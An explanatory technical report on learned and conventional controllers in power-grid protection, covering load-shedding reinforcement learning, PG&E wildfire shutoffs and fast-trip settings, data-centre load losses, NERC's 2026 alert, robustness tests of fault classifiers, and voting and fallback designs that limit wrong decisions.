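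Constrained learning separates the safety requirement from the rest of the reward. Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems*, trained a controller to maximise

E[r] + λE[f],

where E is the average over simulated events and f is negative when a voltage leaves its permitted range. The multiplier λ doubles after any violation in training and halves when there is none, so engineers don't have to guess a fixed penalty.

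The researchers showed results for two faults on the 39-node grid, one of which was absent from training. The constrained controller met the recovery standard for the trained fault, while an unconstrained one left three substations below 90 percent of normal voltage after half a second. The constrained controller also did better on the new fault. Two faults are too few to estimate how often it would fail, and a constraint on the average across events doesn't guarantee safety in each one.

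The permitted range also has a surprisingly high upper limit of 150 percent of normal voltage. In the overvoltage study by Albustami and colleagues, relays disconnected plants at 110 percent. A load-shedding controller could therefore satisfy its safety constraint while raising the voltage enough to start a different cascade. PNNL's 2019 reward doesn't penalise high voltage either.

### Actions that arrive late

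PNNL's controller chooses an action every 0.1 seconds. That is fast enough to respond to stalled motors, which hold the voltage down for seconds, but too slow for the Jim Bridger plant, where the coal units must trip within 83 milliseconds. Measurement, communication and the breaker add further delay. In the earlier example of an isolated grid whose frequency falls by 1 hertz per second, the frequency drops another 0.1 hertz with every extra 100 milliseconds of delay.

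The main remedy is to do the heavy computation during training, which explains the difference between 0.13 and 23.7 seconds in the PNNL test. This works only if the simulator includes the other delays. Sami and colleagues let their controller act after every outage, no matter how soon the next would follow. Zhou and colleagues cite outage records in which waves of failures typically came 10 to 20 minutes apart. That leaves plenty of time early in a cascade, but in Spain the last large groups of plants tripped within about two seconds. A controller that performs well in these simulations might get only one or two chances to act in the final phase of a real cascade.

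### Controllers that react to each other

Suppose the voltage in a region is low and shedding 100 megawatts of load would restore it. Two controllers measure the low voltage, and each sheds 100 megawatts. Each responds correctly to its own measurements, but together they disconnect twice as much load as necessary and may push the voltage too high. Voting between redundant copies of either controller would not prevent this, because every copy would make the same decision.

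If each controller sheds only 50 megawatts, the total is right, but a broken communication link at one of them leaves the region 50 megawatts short. Conventional schemes face the same problem when they make repeated decisions. The Jim Bridger formula therefore subtracts generation that the scheme has just dropped, because a scan based on an old flow measurement could otherwise order a second, unnecessary trip.

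Learned controllers make coordination harder because retraining one can change its behaviour in ways that the others did not encounter in training. One remedy is to train them together. *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) used a shared evaluation to train a group of controllers that then acted separately. The controllers stabilised a simulated 39-node grid in all 24 trials, which covered five faults from training and three new ones. If the trials were independent, this result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12 percent. The controllers damped swings between generators rather than disconnecting anything, so the study doesn't show that joint training would prevent excessive load shedding.

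### What runs on real grids

Conventional remedial action schemes and load-shedding relays are in service and act without operator approval. All the tests of learned emergency controllers described above took place in simulation. The contest programs and the controllers that switch lines during cascades also operate only simulated grids.

PNNL's project came closest to practical use. PNNL (2019) presented the first version as decision support for operators and reported that it cut the number of affected customers by 20 to 65 percent in a test environment. PNNL (2021) described a more ambitious goal of responding automatically within seconds of a disturbance. The team then tested the controller on models and data from PacifiCorp, the utility that operates the Jim Bridger scheme, and connected it to commercial software that estimates the grid's state.

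According to the final report, response time improved by about 20 percent and the amount of generation tripped improved by 70 percent compared with "today's industrial application". These figures are hard to interpret because the report doesn't identify that application or give the number of test cases. The tool's stated purpose is to provide control actions to system operators, which would make it advisory.

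A tool that advises operators still needs their acceptance. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) reports that staff accept a new tool only if it is accurate, available around the clock and easy to replace with manual control when it fails. PNNL released its code publicly, but its final report listed no follow-on funding.

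## Switching off lines and large loads as a precaution

Utilities sometimes switch off a line that has no fault, mostly in California, where a branch blown onto a live wire in dry weather can start a wildfire. This cuts off customers' power to prevent a fire that might never have started. Data centres can also disconnect themselves from the grid as a precaution during a brief dip in voltage, and a grid operator may order them to disconnect in an emergency.

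### When an outage is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a line will start a serious fire if it stays on, L the cost of that fire and C the cost of the outage. If switching off the line removes the whole risk, the utility should do so when

pL > C,

which means whenever p is greater than C/L. If a shutoff removes only part of the risk, p stands for the part it removes.

Suppose a line serves 5,000 customers, and the dangerous wind will last a day. A fire would cost $1 billion, including the value placed on lives lost. The outage has costs of its own, here with invented but plausible numbers:

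| Harm from the outage | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lost service | 5,000 customers × 24 hours × $15 | $1.8 million |
| Deaths among 150 people who use medical equipment at home | 150 × 1/3,000 × $10 million | $0.5 million |
| Total | | $2.3 million |

The break-even probability of a fire is 0.23 percent. If the real probability is 0.2 percent, the expected fire loss is $2 million and the line should stay on. An analyst who left out the people on medical equipment would estimate the cost of the shutoff at only $1.8 million and switch the line off. Switching it off would be the right decision if the utility first gave those 150 people batteries that kept their equipment running.

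An overconfident risk model exaggerates how much risk varies from day to day. Suppose the average risk on windy days is 0.1 percent, and today's real risk is 0.2 percent, but the model puts it at 0.4 percent. The expected fire loss then appears to be $4 million when it is really $2 million, and the utility blacks out 5,000 customers for too little benefit. On days that are safer than average, the same model underestimates the risk. If the fire could reach a town and cost $5 billion, switching off the line is justified once the risk exceeds 0.046 percent. A line with a real risk of 0.06 percent should then be off, but the model might rate it at 0.03 percent, and the utility would leave it on.

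These errors are hard to find afterwards. A risk of 0.4 percent means an average of four fires in 1,000 similar days, and 0.2 percent means two. But even if the model's estimate of 0.4 percent were right, there would be about a 24 percent chance of two fires or fewer over those days. The utility also never learns whether the line would have started a fire on the days it was switched off.

### Planned shutoffs

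California's utilities call a planned wildfire outage a Public Safety Power Shutoff. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which serves much of northern and central California, ordered one on 15 July 2026 and had to justify it to its regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Report to the California Public Utilities Commission* (2026) explains how the company estimates p. One machine-learning model predicts the probability that weather will cause an outage at a given place and hour. It learned from 17 years of weather and about 650,000 outages. A second model predicts the probability that such an outage will ignite something, and PG&E multiplies the two:

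P(ignition) = P(outage) × P(ignition | outage).

PG&E then combines the result with the probability that a fire would become large or catastrophic. A contractor also simulates more than 100 million fires a day to estimate where they would spread. PG&E considers a shutoff only if the weather meets minimum conditions, such as sustained wind above 19 miles per hour and relative humidity below 30 percent.

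The officer in charge decides whether to switch anything off, using a meteorologist's summary of the models' output, federal forecasts and field observations. The learned part is therefore advisory, the lowest of the four levels of authority. The forecasts begin days ahead, which leaves time for this human review.

PG&E also calculates, for each circuit, the ratio of the fire harm avoided to the harm from the outage. All 24 local circuits in the July plan scored above one, the threshold that supports a shutoff. The ratio resembles the rule pL > C, except that the inputs PG&E lists for it don't include the probability that the line will start a fire. PG&E uses that probability earlier, when it selects the circuits. If the ratio does leave out the probability, a score above one shows only that a fire would do more harm than the outage, which is true of nearly any serious fire.

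PG&E gives extra weight to rare disasters and uses the largest number of people affected in the simulations, and both choices raise the ratio. But each simulation covers only eight hours of burning, which PG&E warns can significantly understate the harm. The meteorologist may therefore recommend a shutoff even when the ratio is below one.

The July shutoff cut power to 5,186 customers, 151 of them in PG&E's Medical Baseline programme for people who need electricity for medical reasons. The officer gave the order at 12:30, and the wind eased the next morning. Crews then patrolled the lines and restored power in an average of 3.6 hours. They found no damage or hazards, although nearby weather stations had recorded gusts of up to 55 miles per hour.

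The decision may still have been right, because a sensible precaution against a small risk usually turns out to have been unnecessary, but the outcome fits a pattern. Filsinger Energy Partners (2025), a firm that monitors PG&E, listed five shutoffs between November 2024 and January 2025. Crews found damage or hazards after only one, by far the largest, affecting 21,357 customers. PG&E has counted 1,442 instances of damage or hazards across 31 shutoffs in seven years, or about 47 per shutoff, so a few large windstorms probably account for most of them. The company, which ordered four shutoffs in 2025, estimates that they reduce the risk of catastrophic wildfire in extreme weather by 95 percent.

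People who depend on powered medical equipment can prepare for a planned shutoff if the utility warns them. In July the weather changed too late for PG&E to give public agencies the two to three days' notice they should get, and 16 customers received no warning. During the fires of early 2025, Southern California Edison (SCE) failed to send 307,211 required notifications, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature (2025). SCE later paid a penalty of about $7.9 million for violations in its two shutoffs that January (CPUC, *SED Monthly Performance Report*, 2026).

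### Fast-trip settings

The second wildfire measure leaves the line on but makes its protection more sensitive and faster. When a tree branch touches the wire, the breaker opens within about a tenth of a second. In the relay terms used earlier, the utility gives up some security to gain dependability and speed. It may also lose selectivity, because a breaker near the substation can open before a fuse on a side line melts, and more customers then lose power.

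CPUC's *Protective Equipment and Device Settings (PEDS)* states that utilities cannot warn anyone of the outages these settings cause. San Diego Gas & Electric has used settings of this kind since about 2010, SCE since 2018, and PG&E since 2021.

| | Planned shutoff | Fast-trip settings |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the outage | A forecast of dangerous wind and dryness | Contact with the line, or another apparent fault |
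| Who or what gives the order | An officer of the utility | A relay, after staff have enabled the settings |
| Warning to customers | Usually a day or more | None |
| Customers | 5,186 in PG&E's July 2026 shutoff | About 2 million on PG&E lines that can use the settings |
| Length | Overnight in July 2026 | 137 minutes on average in 2025 |
| Machine learning | Predicts where ignitions are likely | Does not make the trip decision |

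PG&E normally checks once a day whether the fire risk is high enough to enable the settings on a line. This resembles the second level of authority, where a model changes a relay's settings, except that here engineers have chosen both groups of settings in advance. The relay then trips by a fixed rule.

#### Fires avoided

PG&E's *Annual Implementation Report for 2025 Wildfire Mitigation Plan* (2026) lists 57 reportable ignitions (fires that spread more than a metre) in high-threat areas in 2025. This was the lowest number on record and about 58 percent below the 2019 to 2021 average, which implies roughly 80 fewer ignitions a year. After adjusting for weather, PG&E calculates a 69 percent reduction in the ignition rate on protected lines on days of high fire danger.

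Filsinger Energy Partners' *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2026) repeats the 69 percent figure, though its summary says 65 percent. Both are PG&E's comparisons with earlier years, when the company had also buried fewer lines and cleared fewer trees. The reduction also depends on which year is measured. The counts in the report's table of fire sizes add up to 95 reportable ignitions in 2024, only about 29 percent below the 2019–2021 average. Fast trips very likely prevent many fires, but these figures don't show how many.

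#### Outages added

The number of outages on lines with the settings enabled stayed about the same from 2022 to 2025. Over the past few years, PG&E has cut the average length of these outages by 29 percent and the number of customers affected per outage by 15 percent, partly by dividing lines into shorter sections. Some of these outages would also have happened under ordinary settings. PG&E could not identify a cause for 31.9 percent of them. Some of those may have been caused by a bird or branch that left no trace, and others may have been false trips.

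Excluding days of major disruption, the average PG&E customer spent 96 minutes without power in 2015, 276 in 2024 and 224 in 2025. Fast trips explain only part of the increase since 2015. SCE says more sensitive settings and wider criteria for shutoffs were among the reasons its customers also spent longer without power in 2025.

PG&E has added a detector for the high-resistance faults that occur when a wire falls to the ground, which ordinary relays often miss. It detects the harmonics that an electric arc produces. In 2025 it tripped 217 times, and PG&E judged that 45 of those trips probably prevented an ignition. The other trips may also have been responses to real faults, because a fault doesn't always start a fire. By the rule above, the detector is worthwhile if preventing one ignition justifies about five of these outages. That is clearly true in dry grass near a town, but it may not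 be on a wet day.

PG&E is also testing settings with no deliberate delay on 10 circuits, for use only when fire danger is very high. These cut the total clearing time from nine cycles to four. If the current is steady, a fault's energy is proportional to its duration, so the change should reduce that energy by 5/9, or about 55 percent, which is the most PG&E expects. The company's case rests partly on 20 ignitions in very dangerous conditions from 2022 to 2025, of which 11 occurred where the delay was longer than 60 milliseconds. This is some evidence that removing the delay helps, but 20 ignitions are too few to measure the benefit well.

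### Counting the people who lose power

PG&E estimates deaths from a planned shutoff by multiplying customer-minutes without power by a fatality rate from past outages, including the 2003 blackout in New York. It has a separate factor for customers at greater risk, such as those in the Medical Baseline programme, but in the formulas PG&E lists, this factor increases the reliability and financial costs but not the estimated deaths. The formulas would therefore give the same estimated deaths for two outages of the same size and length, even if one affected far more people on ventilators.

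Customer-minutes also don't reflect whether customers were warned. A 20-hour planned shutoff counts almost nine times as much per customer as a 137-minute fast trip. But for someone whose breathing machine has a one-hour battery, the unannounced outage could easily be more dangerous, because nobody has told them to charge a spare battery or stay with a relative. The 137 minutes is also an average, and some fast-trip outages last much longer.

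The data needed for a better estimate are incomplete. For every fast-trip outage, PG&E must report how many schools and hospitals lost power and how many affected customers have medical needs or rely on electricity to stay alive. It must also count customers who depend on a well, since their pumps stop when the power goes out. But PG&E's *EPSS Monthly Outages Report* (2026) explains that the company knows only of those who documented a well when they received a generator rebate. In August 2026, the CPUC ordered all three large utilities to report fast-trip outages and planned shutoffs separately, with more detail on vulnerable people. *CPUC Adopts New Reliability Reporting Requirements for Large Investor-Owned Utilities* (2026), from RCRC, an association of rural counties, notes that the commission declined to require utilities to identify corrective actions for circuits with chronic outages.

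Batteries directly reduce the harm that shutoffs cause. PG&E supplied more than 2,100 portable and 1,600 permanent batteries in 2025. In the worked example, batteries would also lower the probability at which a shutoff becomes worthwhile, so a utility that protects vulnerable customers has more freedom to use shutoffs to prevent fires.

### Why data centres leave the grid

Servers can fail if their voltage drops for more than a small fraction of a second. A data centre therefore has an uninterruptible power supply, made up of batteries and electronics, that takes over when the grid voltage dips, and diesel generators that start if the trouble continues. Cooling equipment has its own protection. For the owner, disconnecting costs little more than some fuel, while staying connected risks damage to expensive equipment and interrupted work. Under the rule pL > C, the owner should disconnect at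 the slightest sign of trouble. This calculation omits the harm to everyone else on the grid, much as it did for the Spanish solar plants that tripped early to protect themselves.

On 10 July 2024, a surge arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. According to NERC's incident review, published in January 2025, automatic reclosing kept reconnecting the line while the fault remained, producing six faults in 82 seconds. Relays cleared each one correctly, in 42 to 66 milliseconds. During the faults, the voltage in the area fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

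The data centres' batteries could have covered any one of these dips. But many of the power supplies counted the dips and, after three within a minute, moved the site to backup power until someone reconnected it by hand. The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, although no utility had disconnected it. The frequency rose to 60.047 hertz and the voltage to as much as 107 percent of normal, and operators had to switch off capacitors to bring the voltage down.

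This did not endanger the grid, but the same reaction from several times as much load might. None of the automation involved used machine learning. Reclosing is sensible because most faults are temporary, and so is counting voltage dips to protect servers. The problem arose because each attempt to reclose caused another dip, which the data centres added to their count.

NERC has analysed many such losses since 2022 in the eastern and Texas grids, and NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) states that planning studies had not predicted them. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) states that the losses happen in seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond.

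### What NERC asked for in May 2026

NERC issued a Level 3 alert on 4 May 2026, its highest level and only the third it has ever sent. The alert went to the companies that own, plan and operate the grid. NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) lists seven actions for them:

- collect models of each data centre, including its protection settings and backup supplies;
- study how much of this load could disappear at once, and whether the grid would stay stable;
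- repeat the studies when a site grows, changes its settings or switches to a different use, such as AI training;
- test new sites before they enter service;
- correct weaknesses on the grid side, so that an ordinary fault does not cut off data centres;
- install recorders that capture how the sites behave during disturbances;
- set up direct communication between grid operators and data centres, and use it to send instructions in an emergency.

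Companies only had to acknowledge the NERC alert by 11 May and report on their progress by 3 August. The report consisted of 33 questions, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). NERC will not penalise a company that leaves the actions undone, although some summaries describe them as compulsory.

The actions also only partly cover the Virginia problem. The fifth excludes reductions that customers start themselves, as happened in Virginia. For those, NERC asks grid companies to work with data centres "where possible" to keep them connected through more voltage dips. The recommended pre-service test changes the voltage by 10 percent, but the Virginia dips were 60 to 75 percent deep. A site could pass the test and still disconnect in a similar event, so the recorders and the data on protection settings will probably be more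 useful than the test.

NERC has no direct authority over most data centres yet. It has proposed to register those that draw at least 20 megawatts and connect at 60 kilovolts or more, which would let it write binding standards for them.

### Ordering large loads off in an emergency

A data centre can help the grid by disconnecting on request, although it can disturb the grid if it disconnects unexpectedly. When generation falls short, grid operators disconnect customers as a last resort. During a winter storm in February 2021, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, ordered utilities to shed up to 20,000 megawatts, and millions of homes lost power. The state's health department linked 246 deaths to the storm. Around two thirds were from the cold, though not all of those were due to the outages.

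Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in June 2025, partly to spread this burden differently. The law covers sites that draw 75 megawatts or more. Those that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets their utility cut their demand when ERCOT orders load shedding. If a large site has enough backup generation, ERCOT can also tell it, after reasonable notice, to run on that generation or reduce its demand during an energy emergency. Some critical industrial sites and natural gas facilities are exempt, since cutting off a gas compressor may shut down the power plants it supplies.

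Suppose ERCOT is short of 1,000 megawatts on a cold night when the average home draws 4 kilowatts. It can black out 250,000 homes, or it can move ten 100-megawatt data centres to their own generators. If the generators start, nobody loses heating or medical equipment, and the main drawbacks are the diesel burned and the exhaust fumes. Even if some fail, halting a training run does far less harm than leaving homes without heat. The comparison is closer for a data centre that handles emergency calls or hospital records, and grid operators can't tell from megawatts alone whether a data centre does that work or mines cryptocurrency.

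The order also has to allow for how the sites respond. Ten data centres disconnecting in the same second would cause a jump two thirds as large as the one in Virginia, so an operator would do better to disconnect them one after another. A generation shortage often gives enough warning for a person to order this sequence. If the frequency is already collapsing, only automatic load shedding is fast enough.

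## Containing a wrong decision

Every controller described so far sometimes makes a wrong decision. A grid that follows the N-1 rule can usually withstand one such decision but may not withstand ten at once. Engineers can add devices that overrule, delay or cap a controller's actions, but nearly all of these reduce one kind of error by increasing another. They are also less useful if they fail for the same reasons as the controller.

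### What can mislead many controllers at once

Suppose 100 substations each have a 1 percent chance of a false trip during a large disturbance, so on average one trips falsely. If their errors are independent, the chance that ten or more trip falsely is less than one in ten million. But if all 100 run the same model on similar measurements, their errors may coincide. In the extreme case, the average is still one false trip, but there is a 99 percent chance that none trips and a 1 percent chance that all 100 do, causing a regional blackout.

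Installing one model in many substations is the most obvious way to create such shared errors. (Nadayil Kizhakkethil and colleagues found that copying a model to a new location can also make it less accurate there.) A faulty update also creates shared errors, even in substations that had worked well for years. A utility could update a few substations first, but it might be months before those substations experience the kind of disturbance that exposes the mistake. Where a line has duplicate devices, it would be safer to update one and leave the other on the old version for a while. In their review, Oelhaf and colleagues call for updates that engineers can trace and audit, which would help a utility find every copy of a bad version.

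Clock errors can also affect many devices at once. Some relays and learned detectors compare measurements from distant places, and a shift of even a millisecond between them can make equal currents look different. The error cancels out if the clocks at both ends are wrong by the same amount, but if substations lose their common time signal and their clocks drift apart, every device that compares their measurements could be affected within the same hour.

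Conventional devices also share errors. PAC World's *Centralized Protection Protection* reports that transmission grid faults have unnecessarily triggered the protection of inverter-based plants and data centres multiple times, much as happened in Virginia in 2024.

### Missing and distorted measurements

*Robustness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Fault Classification and Localization* (Oelhaf, Pashaei and colleagues, December 2025) tested what happens when a learned model loses part of its data. The study used 9,023 simulated faults on a 90-kilovolt grid with three substations and eight relays. A small neural network had to identify each fault's type and position on the line from 50 milliseconds of measurements.

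| Missing data | F1 score for fault type | Average location error (% of line length) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.990 | 7.8 |
| All currents | 0.990 | 13.4 |
| All voltages | 0.990 | 20.6 |
| One of the three phases | 0.85–0.87 | 9.8 |
| Everything from the middle substation | At least 0.985 | 15.9 |
| Everything for 5 to 20 milliseconds | 0.986–0.990 | 7.5–7.7 |
| 63 of every 64 samples | 0.894 | 14.7 |

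Losing all the voltages did not affect how well the network identified the type of fault, because the currents still covered all three phases. Losing a single phase lowered the F1 score by about 13 percent. Fault location was more sensitive to missing measurements. Without voltages, the network did only slightly better than always guessing the middle of the line, which gives an average error of about 25 percent of the line's length if faults are spread evenly along it.

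Losing any one relay at the middle substation barely changed the location error, because its neighbours supplied similar information, but losing all the relays there at once doubled the error. A utility that tested its model by disconnecting one device at a time would not discover this.

These results probably understate the harm from a sudden failure. The paper doesn't make clear whether the researchers retrained the network for each kind of loss. Reducing the number of samples normally changes the size of the network's input, which suggests that they did, at least in those tests. A network trained to work without voltages may do much better than one that loses them during a storm. The study also covers only the type and location of faults, so it doesn't show how many false or missed trips the losses would cause.

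Wrong data can be harder to handle than missing data, because the controller may not detect that anything is wrong. Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026), in *A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, added noise, shifted the clocks and imitated saturated current transformers. (A current transformer saturates when the current is too large for its iron core, and its output then no longer follows the real waveform. This is most likely during severe faults, and it can happen at several relays near the fault at once.)

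The most accurate model on clean data was not always the most robust. When locating faults, a neural network's average error rose from 10.2 to 24.4 percent of the line's length in the worst case, while that of gradient-boosted trees rose from 14.8 to 20.6 percent. The network was more robust at classifying fault type. Its F1 score stayed above 0.95, while heavy noise reduced the trees' score from 0.745 to 0.274.

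A conventional method that compares both ends of the line had an average location error of only 2.7 percent on clean data, but the researchers gave it an advantage by supplying the line's true electrical properties and specifying which phases to examine. They did not test it on the distorted data, so we don't know whether it would have kept its lead.

### Deliberately altered measurements

An attacker with access to a grid's data could alter it so that a model makes the wrong decision. Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026) reports that several studies by a laboratory there have shown that manipulated data can trick AI systems.

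The laws of physics make it harder to deceive a model by altering grid measurements than by altering photographs. Changing one current may make it inconsistent with every other measurement nearby, while a photograph with a few changed pixels still looks plausible. According to the *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026), simple alterations that work well against image classifiers may therefore fail against detectors of false grid data. But the report also describes alterations that evade both a learned detector and the conventional physical check, so neither is a complete defence.

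*Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025) replaces a single detector with a varied pool of neural networks, since data prepared to fool one network may not fool the others. In simulations, the pool detected such attacks with up to 94.2 percent accuracy. Accuracy rose above 99 percent when the operator also made moderate changes to the electrical properties of some lines, which slightly raised the cost of running the grid. The principle of using different models also applies to trip decisions, although these networks only detect false data and do not order trips.

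Even at 99 percent, some altered data would get through. Saman Zonouz, who leads the Georgia Tech laboratory, argues that the goal should be a grid that keeps operating safely when an AI system fails or is compromised by an attacker. That calls for limits on what a wrong decision can do, whatever its cause.

### Designs that limit the damage

| Design | What it reduces | What it increases |
|---|---|---|
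| A conventional relay can also trip by itself | Missed trips | False trips, since either device can cause one |
| The learned model can only block the relay's trip | False trips | Missed trips |
| The learned model must permit the relay's trip | False trips | Missed trips, including those caused by a broken link |
| Two of three devices must agree | Both kinds of error, if the devices fail independently | Cost, and sometimes delay |
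| A limit on how much can be disconnected in a given time | Excessive disconnection | Too little disconnection in a severe emergency |
| A check against circuit laws | False trips caused by bad data | Missed or late trips when a real fault fails the check |
| Fallback to fixed settings | Errors of a learned model without reliable data | Errors that fixed settings make on an unusual grid |

#### An independent relay

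A conventional relay with its own connection to the breaker still trips if the learned model misses a fault. The relay needs its own sensors and power supply, because a broken shared sensor can disable both devices. The relay doesn't prevent false trips by the learned model, so this arrangement suits a detector that finds faults the relay would miss, such as a fallen wire on dry ground, provided that the detector's false trips are rare enough to accept.

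#### Blocking and permitting

If false trips are the main problem, the utility can let the learned model stop the relay from tripping. In a blocking design, the relay trips unless the model sends a block signal. In a permissive design, the relay trips only if the model sends a permission signal. The two designs give the same result while everything works, but if the model stops responding, the relay can still trip only in the blocking design.

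If the link to the model is down during 1 percent of faults, a permissive design leaves those faults connected until a backup relay clears them. A blocking design clears all of them, but while the link is down it also allows the relay's false trips that the model would have stopped. Blocking is usually safer where an uncleared fault would endanger people or make generators lose step.

Engineers can also let the model block only the fast trip, not the delayed backup zone. A wrong block then delays the trip instead of preventing it. The delay can still be serious, because one about as long as Zone 2's left a generator barely stable in the Texas simulation.

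#### Limits on the amount disconnected

A cap on how much a controller can disconnect at once limits the damage from a wrong decision, even if no one knows why the controller was wrong. The scheme at Jim Bridger already has such a cap and is allowed to trip at most two of the plant's four coal units in one scan.

But a real emergency may require shedding more load than the cap allows. Suppose an isolated grid of 10,000 megawatts loses 1,000 megawatts of generation, and its frequency starts to fall by 1 hertz per second. If the cap lets the controller shed only 500 megawatts, the frequency keeps falling at about half that rate until something else responds. Ordinary load-shedding relays must therefore be exempt from the cap.

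The cap also has to cover all the controllers together. If 20 controllers may each shed 100 megawatts, one faulty update could still disconnect 2,000 megawatts. The cap should not apply to relays that clear short circuits, because holding back a necessary trip to stay under the cap could cause the kind of long fault that blacked out parts of Florida in 2008.

#### Checks against circuit laws

The currents entering a substation must equal the currents leaving it. Suppose 600 amperes enter on one line, and 350 and 250 leave on two others. If the sensor on the 350-ampere line fails and reads zero, the measured totals differ by 350 amperes, and a simple check that compares them can stop the controller from acting on the bad reading.

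However, differential protection relies on the same kind of imbalance to detect a short circuit, so a check that rejects every imbalance would also reject some real faults. Engineers can distinguish a short circuit from a dead current sensor by also measuring voltage, which drops only in a short circuit. This method fails if an attacker alters both measurements consistently, or if a severe fault saturates the current transformers.

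#### Fallback to fixed settings

When a controller's data fails a check or stops arriving, the protection can return to settings that engineers chose beforehand. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies in the US and abroad, advises companies to define thresholds for defaulting to non-AI systems and to have mechanisms that return a process to conventional automation or manual control. An operator can also order the return to preset settings, but for a short circuit it has to be automatic.

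The guidance also recommends safe operating bounds to help detect drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as conditions move away from its training data. Bounds on the model's outputs alone could miss drift, since a wrong output can still fall within the normal range.

The fixed settings may be unsuitable at that moment. In the earlier example of a feeder running on batteries, a short circuit draws 480 amperes and the relay's normal setting is 800. If the learned model had lowered the relay's setting and then loses its data, a return to 800 leaves the feeder unprotected against that fault. Pond and colleagues describe a better backup for when an adaptive scheme's communication link fails, which uses local relay functions that also respond to low voltage. A fault near an inverter may hardly change the inverter's current, but it can still lower the voltage.

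### The arithmetic of voting

Let p be the probability that one device gives a false trip signal during a disturbance. If the devices fail independently, the probability that the whole arrangement trips falsely is

- one of two devices is enough to trip: 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p²;
- both of two must agree: p²;
- two of three must agree: 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

The last formula adds the three ways in which exactly two devices can be wrong to the one way in which all three can.

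For missed trips, let q be the probability that one device misses a fault. One-of-two voting misses the fault only if both devices do, which has probability q². Two-of-two voting misses it if either device does, which has probability 2q − q². For two-of-three voting, the same formula applies to both kinds of error.

If each device has a 0.001 probability of tripping falsely, the probability of a false trip is 0.001999 with one-of-two voting, 0.000001 with two-of-two and 0.000002998 with two-of-three. Requiring two of two devices to agree appears to make false trips about a thousand times rarer than relying on one device.

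Now suppose that 10 percent of each device's errors have a cause that affects all of them, such as a bad setting, a wrong clock or a flaw in the same model. The shared errors have a probability of 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001, and voting can't remove them because every device makes them at once. The remaining 0.0009 is independent. For two-of-two voting, the total is approximately

0.0001 + 0.0009² = 0.0001 + 0.00000081 = 0.00010081.

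The table gives the number of errors per million disturbances or faults, assuming that q is also 0.001.

| Arrangement | False trips, independent | False trips, 10% shared | Missed trips, independent | Missed trips, 10% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One device | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One of two | 1,999 | 1,899 | 1 | 101 |
| Two of two | 1 | 101 | 1,999 | 1,899 |
| Two of three | 3 | 102 | 3 | 102 |

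About 99 percent of the false trips that remain with two-of-two voting come from shared errors. These errors shrink the thousandfold improvement to tenfold, and requiring ten devices to agree would still leave 100 false trips per million. Reducing the shared portion from 10 percent to 1 percent would cut false trips under two-of-two voting to about 11 per million. So once two devices vote, making them different prevents far more false trips than adding a third of the same kind.

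The figure of 10 percent is only an illustration. Three copies of one neural network that receive the same measurements share nearly all their errors, so a vote among them protects mainly against broken hardware. A learned model and a differential relay from another manufacturer would probably share fewer errors, but a saturated current transformer could still cause errors in both. Utilities could estimate the overlap by running both on the same recorded disturbances and counting how often they are wrong together.

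Voting also affects speed, because two-of-two voting has to wait for the slower device, while one-of-two voting acts as soon as the faster one responds. If a learned detector takes 2 milliseconds and a conventional relay takes 20, requiring both to agree delays the trip decision to 20 milliseconds.

### Local relays or central software

Most of the designs above leave a local relay some authority. In *The future of electrical power grid protection* (2026), Bobcek, Bencsik and colleagues propose letting central software temporarily suspend that authority. They argue that a local relay has too little information on a grid full of inverters, whose fault currents are low. Software that has data on which solar plants are running and how the network is connected could calculate a better setting or order the trip itself.

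Before the software may act, it compares two sources of data. One is the relay's fast measurement. The other comes from inverters and meters over a separate, slower network. The check is

|V₁ − V₂| / V₀ < ε,

where V₁ and V₂ are the two voltage readings, V₀ is the normal voltage and ε is typically 2 to 5 percent. If the readings agree, the software can block functions in the local relay and take over the decision. If they don't, the relay returns to its own conservative settings. An attacker would have to alter both sources consistently to pass the check.

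The check can fail during a fault because one source is slower than the other. If a short circuit halves the voltage on a 230-volt feeder, the relay measures 115 volts at once, while the slower network still reports 230. The readings differ by 50 percent of the normal voltage, so the check fails and the software loses its authority. Bobcek and colleagues try to avoid this by comparing the sources over time and concentrating on conditions before the fault, but then the software acts on a check it made before the emergency.

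The paper concludes that the arrangement is viable for overloads and voltage problems that develop over seconds. In its example, the voltage on a street with many solar panels rises above the limit of 252 volts. A conventional relay might disconnect the whole feeder, but the software would confirm that the panels are producing heavily and signal their inverters to reduce output, avoiding an unnecessary outage. The evidence is thin because the test simulated only one low-voltage feeder, the highest voltage reported is 245 volts, which is below the limit, and the paper gives no rates of false or missed trips.

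PNNL researchers trained the load-shedding controller described earlier, but PNNL found that protection that is purely data-driven or constantly adapts is unlikely to scale economically. Both kinds require extensive design studies, and they fit poorly with the tests that engineers already trust. PNNL prefers local relays with transparent rules, including some that respond to sudden changes in the imbalance between phases and remain accurate on grids with many inverters. It would use machine learning at the design stage to find which measurements best separate faults from other events. Any mistake in the learning would then end up in a rule that engineers can read before installing it.

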